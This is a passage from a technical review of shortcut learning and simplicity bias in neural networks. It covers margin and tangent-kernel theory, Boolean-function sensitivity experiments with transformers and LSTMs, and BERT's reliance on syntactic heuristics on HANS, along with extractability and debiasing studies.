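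Their explanation concerns where training ends. If a linear model can separate the data, gradient descent on cross-entropy (here the logistic loss) converges in direction to the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Using the stable cue alone requires a weight of 1, while the shortcut gives the same margin on most examples with a weight of 0.1. The shortcut gets the remaining examples wrong, but the model can correct them by memorising their noise. It does this by setting its noise weights to a scaled sum of those examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. With d noise inputs, the correction raises the margins of those examples in proportion to d but disturbs the other margins only in proportion to √d. Puli and colleagues prove that the solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable cue when d is large enough, the shortcut is strong enough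 and it gets few enough examples wrong.

In the amplitude example, the margin account also predicts weights of 3 to 1, but its smallest-weight solution does not depend on which cue the model learned first, whereas starvation gives the early cue a lasting advantage. Puli and colleagues point out that their linear task violates an assumption of the starvation theory, although spectral decoupling works on that task.

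They attribute its success to more equal margins. In this task, a linear model with fewer inputs than examples can give every example exactly the same margin only if it uses the stable cue alone. They therefore tested four losses that discourage large margins, including spectral decoupling. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst-performing group, averaged over two runs. The tasks were identifying hair colour, telling water birds from land birds, and detecting toxic comments, where mentions of demographic groups served as the shortcut.

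| Training | Hair colour | Birds | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Three other margin losses | 79.4–82.8 | 75.9–78.6 | 67.8–69.6 |

All the margin losses helped, but the ordinary network scored 72.8 per cent on hair colour, far above the 40.4 per cent that Pezeshki and colleagues reported for ordinary training on the same dataset. Puli and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate and weight decay could shift this figure by more than 20 points. Part of the gain that Pezeshki and colleagues reported may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline.

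### Shortcuts as eigenfunctions of the tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel makes it possible to calculate learning speed instead of observing it. The kernel measures how much a small training step on one example changes the output on another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In an extremely wide network K hardly changes during training. An eigenfunction φ is a pattern of outputs that the kernel merely rescales, so that averaging K(x, x′)φ(x′) over the data gives κφ(x). The number κ is its eigenvalue. Under squared-error loss, the error along this pattern shrinks as exp(−ηκt), so a larger eigenvalue means faster learning.

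*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* applies this to a linear network and data that fall into clusters. Suppose cluster k holds a share πₖ of the examples and has mean μₖ, all clusters have variance σ² in every direction, and their means are at right angles. The eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k is then

κₖ = σ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖².

Most training examples contain the shortcut, so its clusters are larger and the network learns their directions faster. The paper also derives the weight that remains on each direction at the end of training, which is, apart from its sign,

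wₖ = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (σ² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²).

When the cluster means have length 1 and the variance within each cluster is 0.1, a cluster with 45 per cent of the examples gets a weight of 0.82 and a cluster with 5 per cent gets 0.33. If the variance is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98. The larger cluster therefore keeps a substantial advantage only when examples vary enough within clusters. Eigenvalues also predict the final weights imperfectly, because a longer mean always raises the eigenvalue but can lower the weight.

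Squared error does not reward ever larger margins, so this bias must have another source. The paper also proves that as the spectral decoupling penalty grows, the relative weights approach those from squared error, including the bias. The apparent conflict with Puli and colleagues comes from a difference in the data. Their stable cue equals the label exactly, so a model can use it to give every example the same margin, whereas variation within the clusters makes equal margins impossible in the clustered data.

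To apply the idea to real images, the researchers measured how closely a set of labels aligned with the top eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18. On photographs of birds and faces, shortcut labels aligned better than the true labels. This is weak evidence that alignment predicts reliance, because the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions. In a cleaner test, they enlarged a patch in the corner of digit images from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels. Alignment rose with patch size, although the rule connecting patch and label stayed the same. They did not test whether reliance also rose.

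### Is speed or complexity prior?

Simplicity may still explain why a network learns one cue faster than another. Amplitude affects speed, but cues of equal amplitude also differ in speed, and there the rule that defines each cue may be the cause. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used inputs that are strings of n values, each +1 or −1, so all values have the same amplitude. The core cue is the parity of c values and always gives the correct label. The spurious cue is the parity of s other values, with s smaller than c, and gives the correct label with probability p.

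For a network with one hidden layer, they calculate the gradients at the start of training. Up to a constant, the gradient for the spurious cue is larger than that for the core cue by a factor of

(2p − 1) · n^((c − s)/2).

With 20 values, parities of 4 and 10, and p = 0.9, the factor is about 6,400. The number of values in each parity determines the speed here, and the experimenter fixes that number in advance. Qiu and colleagues instead define a cue's complexity as the time gradient-based training takes to learn it. This makes "networks learn simple cues first" true by definition, so it can't show that complexity determines learning speed. Prequential code length raises a similar problem.

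Their theory also shows how severe starvation is. Once the network makes the best possible use of the spurious cue, the gradient for the core cue falls to 4p(1 − p) times what it would be without that cue. This factor is 36 per cent for p = 0.9, about 4 per cent for p = 0.99, and zero for p = 1, so starvation is complete only if the spurious cue never fails. In experiments with an unlimited supply of fresh examples, networks eventually learned the core cue perfectly even at p = 0.99. They took longer when the spurious cue was simpler, and much longer once p passed a threshold. The rule that a network relies on whichever cue lowers the loss first therefore predicts the early stage of training better than the final result, unless the data or the training time runs out.

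An experimenter can separate learning speed from complexity by changing a cue's amplitude or frequency without changing its rule. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, did this with three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. They trained ResNet-18s on classes that each combined two of these cues, then tested the networks on images that combined cues from different classes. The networks preferred cues that covered more pixels. The preference reversed when the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest cues, and at equal sizes they found no preference for shape, texture or colour.

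Together with the rescaling experiments of Hermann and colleagues, this is strong evidence that the complexity of the rule does not by itself determine which cue a network relies on. It is less clear that learning speed does, because Wolff and Wolff changed the sizes in the test images too. A larger cue may sway the output more at test time however the network learned it, just as amplitude in the two-input model affects both learning and the output. Testing all the networks on cues of equal size would isolate the effect of learning. Changing how often a cue appears changes its predictivity as well as how fast it is learned, because the cue can't predict the labels of examples it is missing from.

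Lampinen and colleagues avoided both problems by training the slower, hard cue first. When they counted all the activity related to the hard cue's inputs, this order removed the easy cue's dominance and sometimes slightly reversed it. With simultaneous training, the easy cue still dominated by a wide margin. This is evidence that learning speed affects how strongly a network represents a cue, but the experiment did not measure reliance because each cue had its own output. When cues did compete, Shah and colleagues' slab-trained network still picked up a linear cue, which gradient starvation alone would not predict.

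Changing the training procedure can also change how much a network relies on each cue, even when the rules stay the same. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that, on Qiu and colleagues' Boolean data, networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the simple spurious cue, while those trained with the optimiser Adam made more use of the core cue. Adam scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. In the two-input model, this would make both weights grow equally fast and reduce the ratio of contributions from 9:1 to 3:1.

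Batch size may matter as well. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models training as a game whose players are the training examples. Each example has two strategies: its gradient can mainly strengthen either a core subnetwork or a shortcut subnetwork. The payoff is the drop in that example's own loss after an update, and strategies with higher payoffs spread, apart from rare random switches. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the shortcut strategy takes over when every update uses the whole training set, and the core strategy takes over when updates use small random batches. In a small batch each example makes up a larger share of the update, so the core strategy has a good payoff even when few examples use it.

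The proof assumes that the two subnetworks already exist and barely interact. Qiu and colleagues found largely separate groups of neurons for the two cues, but nobody has proved that training must produce them. In Li and colleagues' experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour. In one run, the network first lowered its loss by learning colour but later came to rely more on the digit.

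The Boolean data also offer a way to set speed against program length. Besides parities, Qiu and colleagues used "staircase" rules, which output the sign of

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d.

A program for a staircase needs a running sum as well as the running product that computes parity, so it is slightly longer than a program for parity. But the time needed to learn a staircase grows only polynomially with d, because each short term helps the network find the next, while the time needed to learn parity grows exponentially. Qiu and colleagues paired parities only with parities and staircases only with staircases. If a staircase competed with a parity of the same number of values, the network would rely on the parity if it preferred cues with shorter programs, and on the staircase if it preferred cues it learns faster.

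## Boolean rules and the preference for low sensitivity

A rule on ten bits can be written as a table of 1,024 outputs. From this table, we can calculate exactly how often flipping a single bit changes the output, check whether a single flat boundary separates the classes, and search for the shortest formula in a chosen language. None of this is possible for cues in photographs. Boolean tasks also include parity, which has a short program but the highest possible average sensitivity, so program length and sensitivity lead to opposite predictions about it.

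Many Boolean experiments involve no competition between cues. If a network fails to learn the only simple rule that fits the training labels, that shows the rule is hard for the network, but not that the network prefers another rule. An experiment can show a preference only if at least two rules fit the labels about equally well.

### Random weights and random labels

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) divides average sensitivity by the length of the string. The result is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output. It is 0 for a constant rule, 1 for parity, and about ½ for a rule picked at random from all possible rules.

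On 20-bit strings, transformers with random weights computed less sensitive functions than LSTMs with random weights. When the weights were drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, while LSTMs computed more sensitive ones, though still below ½. With the starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and transformers had the lower.

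Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained both architectures on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels until they made no training errors. There are about a trillion such strings, so the labels left the function undetermined on almost all of them. Sensitivity rose in both architectures during training but was still lower in the transformers at the end. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labelled by random rules. The trained networks labelled the remaining strings in a way that made the whole function less sensitive than the original rule.

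These results show a preference, because a vast number of functions fit the training data, but the preference may not be for low sensitivity itself. Functions of low sensitivity also tend to have short descriptions, as Bhattamishra and colleagues note, although some functions with short descriptions are highly sensitive.

### Parity, sparse parity and majority

Parity of all the bits is one of those exceptions. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared it with sparse parity, which depends on only a few bits, using 30,000 training strings of 40 bits. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while transformers struggled to fit even the training set. When the parity depended on only four bits, transformers learned it, but LSTMs memorised the training set and did little better than chance on new strings.

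Full parity has an average sensitivity of 40 and sparse parity has 4, so the transformers succeeded on the less sensitive rule. Program length gives the opposite order, because a program for sparse parity must also specify which four input bits count, which takes about 16 bits. The LSTMs' results fit a different kind of description length, the size of an automaton that reads the string from left to right. Such an automaton needs only two states for full parity but more for sparse parity, because it must also keep track of its position. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that LSTMs resemble these automata.

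Wrong labels introduce some competition, because a network can learn only the rule or also memorise the exceptions. Memorising exceptions to a sparse rule makes the learned function more sensitive, because a memorised string disagrees with most of its neighbours. With 5 to 20 per cent of the labels flipped, transformers still learned the four-bit parity perfectly and did not fit the wrong labels at first, though some memorised them after much longer training. LSTMs memorised the wrong labels and stayed at chance. The researchers also tested rules that take the majority of five bits, in strings of 50 to 200 bits, and rules that copy one bit, in strings of 100 to 700 bits, with up to 30 per cent wrong labels. Transformers generalised almost perfectly, while the LSTMs' accuracy fell below 75 per cent on the longer strings.

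Bhattamishra and colleagues say that a low-sensitivity bias does not explain transformers' success on sparse parity. Their transformers could learn the parity of four bits out of 40 from as few as 2,500 examples, but not the parity of five bits out of 100. Between these two tasks, average sensitivity rises only from 4 to 5 and sensitivity divided by length falls from 0.10 to 0.05, but the number of possible sets of bits grows from about 91,000 to 75 million. When the strings varied in length, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well on similar tasks.

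### Why parity is hard for transformers

Hahn and Rofin trace the difficulty to the way transformers combine information. An attention layer takes weighted averages over all positions, so in a string of n bits a single bit typically changes the average by about 1/n. Parity requires this small change to reverse the answer. Transformers can magnify the change through layer normalisation, which divides a position's activations by their standard deviation and so has a large effect when that deviation is close to zero.

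Let B(x) be the total magnification that normalisation can produce on string x. Hahn and Rofin prove that

C · E[B(x)²] ≥ as(f) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where as(f) is the average sensitivity, H is the number of attention heads, and C increases with the size of the weights. For parity, as(f) = n, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, and longer strings require larger weights or more magnification. For majority, as(f) is proportional to √n, and the right-hand side shrinks.

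Dividing by a standard deviation near zero is fragile, because a small random change to the weights usually moves the standard deviation away from zero and the network loses its sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility, or sharpness, as the average squared change in the output. They prove that for sufficiently wide networks with outputs of −1 and +1, an arbitrarily small change to the weights produces a sharpness of at least about as(f)/n on long enough strings. For parity the bound is 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For majority and for copying one bit, the bound tends to zero as n grows.

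Experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits agreed with the theory. Sharpness increased with length for parity, while for majority and copying it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. When a transformer learned parity on 25 bits, its sharpness jumped just as its loss suddenly dropped.

The theory has two gaps. First, it describes the shape of the loss around a solution, which affects what a network learns only if gradient descent tends to avoid sharp solutions. Second, it concerns very long strings. In practice, layer normalisation adds a small term to the variance to avoid division by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that with this term, any given transformer fails on every non-constant rule once the strings are long enough, if its outputs must clear a fixed margin. Yet they found that transformers reliably learn majority and copying at moderate lengths. The theorems therefore help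 explain why parity is harder, but they do not predict the length at which a transformer will fail.

The comparison with description length does not depend on these limits. Parity's program in Python is as short as majority's, and Hahn and Rofin show that parity also has a simple program in RASP, a language designed to mirror the operations of a transformer. Transformers still have difficulty learning parity, so a short program, even in a language suited to transformers, does not guarantee that they will learn a function easily.

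Hahn and Rofin also lowered the task's sensitivity without changing the rule, by having the transformer write out the running parity after each bit instead of only the final answer. Each step depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays constant however long the string is. Sharpness remained low even for strings of about 300 bits, and earlier work had found that transformers learn parity well this way. This is better evidence about the effect of sensitivity than a comparison of two different rules, although the running parities also provide a training signal for every intermediate step, which could speed up learning regardless of sensitivity.

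### The low-degree account

Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks prefer functions of low degree. If bits are written as −1 and +1, every function f is a unique sum of products of bits:

f(x) = Σ_P λ_P · Π_{i∈P} xᵢ,

where P runs over all sets of bits. The degree is the number of bits in the largest product with a non-zero coefficient. Let d_k be the sum of the squared coefficients of all products of exactly k bits. Average sensitivity is then

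as(f) = Σ_k k · d_k.

For a rule with outputs −1 and +1 the d_k add up to 1, so average sensitivity is a weighted average of the sizes of the products, while degree is the largest size. The majority of three bits, for example, is

½ · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The majority of three bits has degree 3 and average sensitivity 1.5. The parity of two bits, x₁x₂, has degree 2 and average sensitivity 2. A preference for low degree therefore favours the parity, whereas a preference for low sensitivity favours the majority.

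Hahn and Rofin report that Abbe and colleagues proved their proposed bias for two simplified kinds of model and tested it in transformers on three functions. Degree alone does not explain what transformers find hard. The majority of 25 bits has the same degree as the parity of 25 bits, but transformers learn majority well. In their full account, Abbe and colleagues also consider the size of the coefficients, which distinguishes the two rules because the product of all 25 bits has 2.6 per cent of the total weight in majority and all of it in parity.

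Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, give some theoretical support to both accounts. They prove that, for a transformer with simplified attention, the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel never increase with the number of bits in a product, provided that odd sizes are compared only with odd sizes and even sizes only with even ones. Within each group, larger products are therefore learned no faster than smaller ones, but the proof does not predict whether a product of two bits or one of three is learned first. Experiments on sparse parities cannot separate the accounts either, because the parity of k bits has both degree k and average sensitivity k.

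### Two sets of tokens that fit the same labels

Vasudeva and colleagues also ran a true competing-cue experiment, using a single attention layer and sequences of tokens. One cue was a marker, a token that appeared only with one label. The other was a vote between two sets of common tokens, one for each label, with 16 or 20 tokens in each set. Every sequence contained tokens from both sets but more from the set for its own label. Both cues predicted every training label.

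They measured sensitivity as the chance that replacing one random token with another changes a rule's answer. In one version, each sequence contained three copies of the marker and the vote was 3 to 2, so a single replacement could change the vote's result but not the marker rule's answer. In the other, the marker appeared once and the vote was 12 to 5, so a single replacement could change only the marker rule's answer. For the conflict test, they replaced the markers with those of the opposite label.

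| | Three markers, vote of 3 to 2 | One marker, vote of 12 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: marker | 0 | 0.034 |
| Sensitivity: vote | 0.288 | 0 |
| Tokens the rule must list: marker | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens the rule must list: vote | 32 | 40 |
| Signal strength: marker | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| Signal strength: vote | 0.18 | 1.11 |
| Cue the network relied on | marker | vote |

Accuracy on the conflict test fell to 0 with three markers but stayed high with one. The network relied on whichever cue was less sensitive, so its preference reversed when the cues' relative sensitivity reversed.

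Signal strength predicts this reversal. The table gives it as half the gap between the classes along each cue's direction, with sequences represented by their token counts. In both versions the network relied on the cue with the wider gap, as in the rescaling experiments of Hermann and colleagues. Description length does not predict the reversal, because the marker rule lists far fewer tokens in both versions. The number of linear pieces does not predict it either, because each cue needs only one threshold on a weighted count of tokens. Repeating a marker or widening a vote strengthens the signal and also protects the answer from a single token replacement, so this experiment is evidence against description length but cannot separate the effect of low sensitivity from that of a strong signal.

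Studies that extend sensitivity to images and text compare architectures, so they do not show which of two cues a network would use. Vasudeva and colleagues added small random noise to one image patch or word embedding at a time and recorded how often the prediction changed. Vision transformers were less sensitive than convolutional and fully connected networks, and language transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs. Bhattamishra and colleagues extended sensitivity to text in other ways and did not find that transformers consistently ended with lower sensitivity on two sets of labelled reviews. The bias in language tasks may therefore depend on how one measures it.

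### Simpler rules that fit noisy bits

Errors in the input bits can make a less sensitive rule fit as well as the true rule, or better. Suppose the label is the "and" of two bits, but each bit is flipped with probability 0.3 before the network receives it. When the network receives 11, the chance that both original bits were 1 is 0.7², or 49 per cent. The best prediction is therefore 0 for every string, and a network that learns this constant rule will misclassify the clean string 11.

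Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by Simplicity*, trained networks on strings with flipped bits and tested them on clean ones. They prove that, for a random rule on many bits, the best predictor for noisy strings has an expected average sensitivity of about

(n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) ),

where p is the probability of a flip. At p = 0.2 this is 0.34n, compared with 0.5n for the original rule.

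Parity and the majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the best predictor on noisy strings is the rule itself. Transformers learned sparse versions of both from noisy strings. On sparse majorities, at modest noise levels, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. These two rules overstate how well transformers learn rules from noisy data. On 3,200 random rules in ten-bit strings, transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but often failed on clean data, and they failed more as the gap in sensitivity between the rule and its best predictor widened. In these cases the less sensitive rule was also the better predictor, so minimising the loss would favour it even without a simplicity bias.

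To remove this confound, Peters and colleagues searched for a rule that predicts noisy labels almost as well as the best predictor. The rule they chose outputs 1 when three or four of eight relevant bits are 1. With a flip probability of 0.2, the best predictor outputs 1 when two, three or four of those bits are 1. The chosen rule is right on 62.0 per cent of noisy strings and has an average sensitivity of 3.5, compared with 62.4 per cent and 2.6 for the best predictor. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive rule. LSTMs learned neither rule and memorised the training set.

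The two rules are unusually closely matched. They have equally short programs and each needs two thresholds on the number of 1s, so neither program length nor the number of thresholds predicts which rule a network will learn. Sensitivity does, but the less sensitive rule also correlates twice as strongly with the individual bits, so gradient descent may find it sooner. Peters and colleagues then added a term to the loss that penalised low sensitivity. For a narrow range of penalty strengths, transformers learned the original rule, so they were able to represent it even though they did not learn it in ordinary training.

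### Contests between parities

The competing-cue experiments on Paren's data show how far a simpler cue can displace a more predictive one, and whether this differs between transformers and plain feed-forward networks. They cannot show which of sensitivity, degree and program length matters, because each cue is the parity of half the bits in a block, and a longer block raises all three together.

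Neither architecture learned to use a perfect cue of ten bits or more when it appeared alongside five weak cues of four or six bits. Difficulty alone does not explain this failure. With the same 8,000 examples and no other cues, both architectures learned a 16-bit cue perfectly, in at most a tenth of the training steps allowed when the cues competed.

Simpler weak cues did less harm, however. When each weak cue had two bits, its value was a copy of one bit, the simplest non-constant rule, and both architectures learned perfect cues of up to 12 bits. If networks favored the simplest available cue, these weak cues should have interfered most. But they also added only ten bits to the input, instead of 20 or 30, so some of the failure with longer weak cues may come from having more combinations to search. In a related test, Paren replaced one of two cues with pure noise and found that the irrelevant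 bits usually had a smaller effect, which was strongest when data were scarce. Replacing all five weak cues with random bits would control directly for the added bits.

When an 8-bit cue competed with a second cue of varying length and predictivity, both transformers and feed-forward networks used the more predictive cue once they had enough data. Transformers were slightly better at using the 8-bit cue when the second cue was unreliable, and feed-forward networks were usually better at using the second cue when it was long but highly predictive.

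The difference was larger when five cues competed, ranging from a 4-bit cue with 60 per cent predictivity to a 12-bit cue with 100 per cent. Paren arranged the errors so that whenever a cue was wrong, every less predictive cue was wrong too, so combining weak cues could not replace the perfect one. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached about 78 per cent accuracy, close to the 80 per cent the 8-bit cue alone would give. The feed-forward networks mostly memorised the training set and did much worse. They overtook the transformers with more data, but no network came close to 100 per cent.

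Experiments with a single cue showed the same pattern. Transformers lost less accuracy than feed-forward networks when the cue became less reliable, but lost more when its block became longer. This agrees with Bhattamishra and colleagues' results on wrong labels, though the architecture may not be the only cause. Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the feed-forward networks, and only the transformers were trained with dropout and weight decay, which both discourage memorising.

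## Syntactic heuristics in language models

Unlike the networks in Boolean tasks, most language models have already learned from a huge body of text before they are trained on an experiment's labeled sentences. How easily they can use a cue therefore depends on that earlier training as well as on the architecture.

### The HANS test

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. MNLI, a widely used training set, contains 392,702 such pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that networks trained on MNLI answer "entailment" on superficial grounds. They described three heuristics and counted the MNLI pairs that support or contradict each one. In each example below, the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

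| Heuristic: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis… | Premise | Hypothesis | Pairs for | Pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap: uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence: is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent: is a complete unit in the premise's parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

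Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the counts for the overlap heuristic include those for the other two. The overlap heuristic gives the right label for 89 per cent of the MNLI pairs it applies to. About half of the pairs it gets wrong have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a network can handle those with another shortcut.

The HANS test set contains 30,000 pairs built from 30 templates, and the heuristics give the right answer for only half of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues tested four networks trained on MNLI, including BERT, a transformer pretrained mainly to fill in missing words. BERT scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test set and almost always recognised entailment in HANS. On the pairs that contradict the heuristics, its overall score was far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its accuracy was 49 per cent on clauses after "if"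 and similar words, as in the table's last example, and 39 per cent on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, BERT got every pair wrong.

BERT has the capacity to avoid these failures. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the same templates as HANS to the training data, BERT performed very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. The sentences are also not especially misleading for people, since paid participants scored 77 per cent on the pairs that contradict the heuristics and 75 per cent on the others.

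HANS is a good test of which cue a network relies on, but weak evidence about whether simplicity predicts that reliance. The overlap heuristic applies to 0.6 per cent of MNLI pairs, and its exceptions make up less than 0.1 per cent, so a network that ignores the exceptions loses very little accuracy on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues also did not measure how simple the heuristics are for any of the networks.

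BERT's scores also vary widely between training runs. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) reports an average of 39 per cent over five runs on the overlap pairs that are not entailments, with a standard deviation of 19 points. In *UNMASK* (2026), the average was 9.5 per cent, and it rose to 54 per cent after training that discounted automatically discovered shortcuts.

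Larger models can still learn the overlap heuristic if it fits their training data. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as BERT, on pairs generated by another copy of the model. They selected pairs so that every entailment had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the conflicting HANS pairs fell towards zero. Randomly selected synthetic pairs did not consistently have this effect. The selected pairs come close to an ideal competing-cue experiment, although some of the generated labels may have been wrong, which would make overlap a better predictor of the labels than entailment itself.

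*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested more recent models by deleting all the nouns or all the verbs from MNLI pairs and measuring how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. Without nouns, GPT-4o kept 56 per cent of it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49 per cent and Mistral Large 3 36 per cent. A RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT) fine-tuned on MNLI kept 72 per cent. The newer models, which were not fine-tuned on the task, depended less on the cues that survived the deletion. Those cues are not necessarily shortcuts, because the remaining words are sometimes enough to determine the answer. The test also does not isolate word overlap.

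### Extractability before fine-tuning

BERT's failures are puzzling because a probe can recover who did what to whom from its activations with over 90 per cent accuracy. Lovering and colleagues proposed that a network uses such information only if the information is easy enough to extract compared with the competing surface cue. They predicted that the easier the intended cue is to extract, the fewer disambiguating examples the network needs before relying on it.

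They first tested this on an LSTM without pretraining. Each input was a sequence of ten numbers from a vocabulary of 50,000. The surface cue was always the presence of the number 2, while the intended cue ranged in difficulty from the presence of the number 1 to whether the first and last numbers were equal. The training set had 200,000 sequences.

The prequential code for "contains a 1" was 0.29 kilobits long, about the same as for the surface cue. The network made no errors on the conflict test once 0.1 per cent of the training examples distinguished these two cues. The code for "first equals last" was 398 kilobits long, and the network kept following the surface cue even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

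Program length does not predict so large a difference. In Python, the hardest intended cue, `s[0]==s[-1]`, is only five characters longer than the surface cue, `2 in s`, but the network's code for the intended cue is about a thousand times as long as its code for the surface cue. Python has an operator for equality, whereas the LSTM has to learn it by comparing numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. The figure of 398 kilobits is also well above the 200 needed to list the labels. Lovering and colleagues explain that the network overfitted the small early blocks and made confident wrong predictions, so the code length measures overconfidence as well as difficulty.

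The main experiment used 20 pairs of cues in English sentences, each pairing a rule of grammar (the intended cue) with a surface cue. The task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. One rule was that words like "ever" must fall within the scope of a negation or something similar. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. The surface cue paired with this rule was the presence of a negative word, which both sentences contain. Other pairs involved subject-verb agreement or sentences with a missing object, and other surface cues included sentence length, tense and particular words.

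Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 sentences and tried seven shares of disambiguating examples. For each pair of cues, they recorded the lowest share at which the model's F-score (a measure of accuracy) exceeded 0.99. They then compared this share with the relative extractability of the intended cue,

code length of the surface cue / code length of the intended cue.

A higher ratio means the intended cue is relatively easier to extract. The rank correlation between this ratio and the share of disambiguating examples the model needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. It was −0.58 for an LSTM with pretrained word vectors, but this network learned the grammatical cue in only 11 of the 20 pairs even when no surface cue competed with it.

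When the grammatical cue was easier to extract, the pretrained models tended to follow it without disambiguating examples. This is the most relevant result for the question of simplicity, because without such examples the two cues were equally predictive.

The ratio predicts the required share well, but several explanations fit this result. For RoBERTa, the code length of the surface cue alone predicted the share almost as well as the ratio did (−0.73), while that of the grammatical cue alone predicted very little (0.14). The RoBERTa result therefore mostly reflects how easy the surface cue is to pick up. Also, Lovering and colleagues could rarely generate sentences with only the grammatical cue, so they measured its code length by training the model to tell disambiguating sentences from sentences with both cues. This is very close to what the model must learn in the main experiment. Finally,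 because the measure is a prequential code length, the result is consistent with the view that learning speed determines which cue the model relies on. Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability is the cause.

An experimenter could test whether extractability causes a model to rely on a cue by changing the cue's extractability before fine-tuning and then repeating the competing-cue experiment. One way to change it is to pretrain the model on more data. Warstadt and colleagues found in 2020 that RoBERTa shifts towards grammatical cues as its pretraining data grow. Judging by the title of *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), the relationship also seems to hold when models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning instead of labelled examples.

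### Extractability after debiasing

If extractability determines reliance, one might expect a network that stops relying on a cue to make that cue harder to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov found the opposite. They studied training methods that reduce reliance on a known or suspected shortcut with the help of a weak model, which is so limited that it learns little except the shortcut. One method multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

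(1 − p_b)^γ,

where p_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the right label and γ sets the strength of the effect. Examples that the shortcut already gets right therefore count for less. In another method, "product of experts", the two models' predictions are multiplied during training, so the main model has more to gain from learning what the weak one misses.

After training, Mendelson and Belinkov froze each model and trained two linear probes on its final representation, one to detect whether a pair had complete word overlap and one to detect the subsequence cue. They report compression, the length of a plain list of the labels divided by the prequential code length, so higher values mean the cue is easier to extract. The table gives averages over five runs of BERT on MNLI, with accuracy in per cent on the HANS pairs that contradict the heuristic.

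| Training | Overlap: compression | Overlap: accuracy | Subsequence: compression | Subsequence: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Reweighted loss | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| Reweighted loss, both models trained together | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Heuristics tended to be easiest to extract from the representations of the models that relied on them least. Increasing γ from 1 to 4 also made both cues easier to extract. Across three datasets and three types of cue, extractability correlated positively with improved accuracy on conflicting examples in six of seven cases. However, on SNLI, another inference dataset, two methods improved accuracy on HANS even though they made the overlap cue slightly harder to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did.

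A plausible reason is that a network has to detect a misleading case to treat it differently. Representing both the word overlap and the evidence against entailment helps it answer "not entailed" when all the words overlap. The increase in extractability was fairly specific to the shortcuts. Nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and subject number, became only slightly more extractable.

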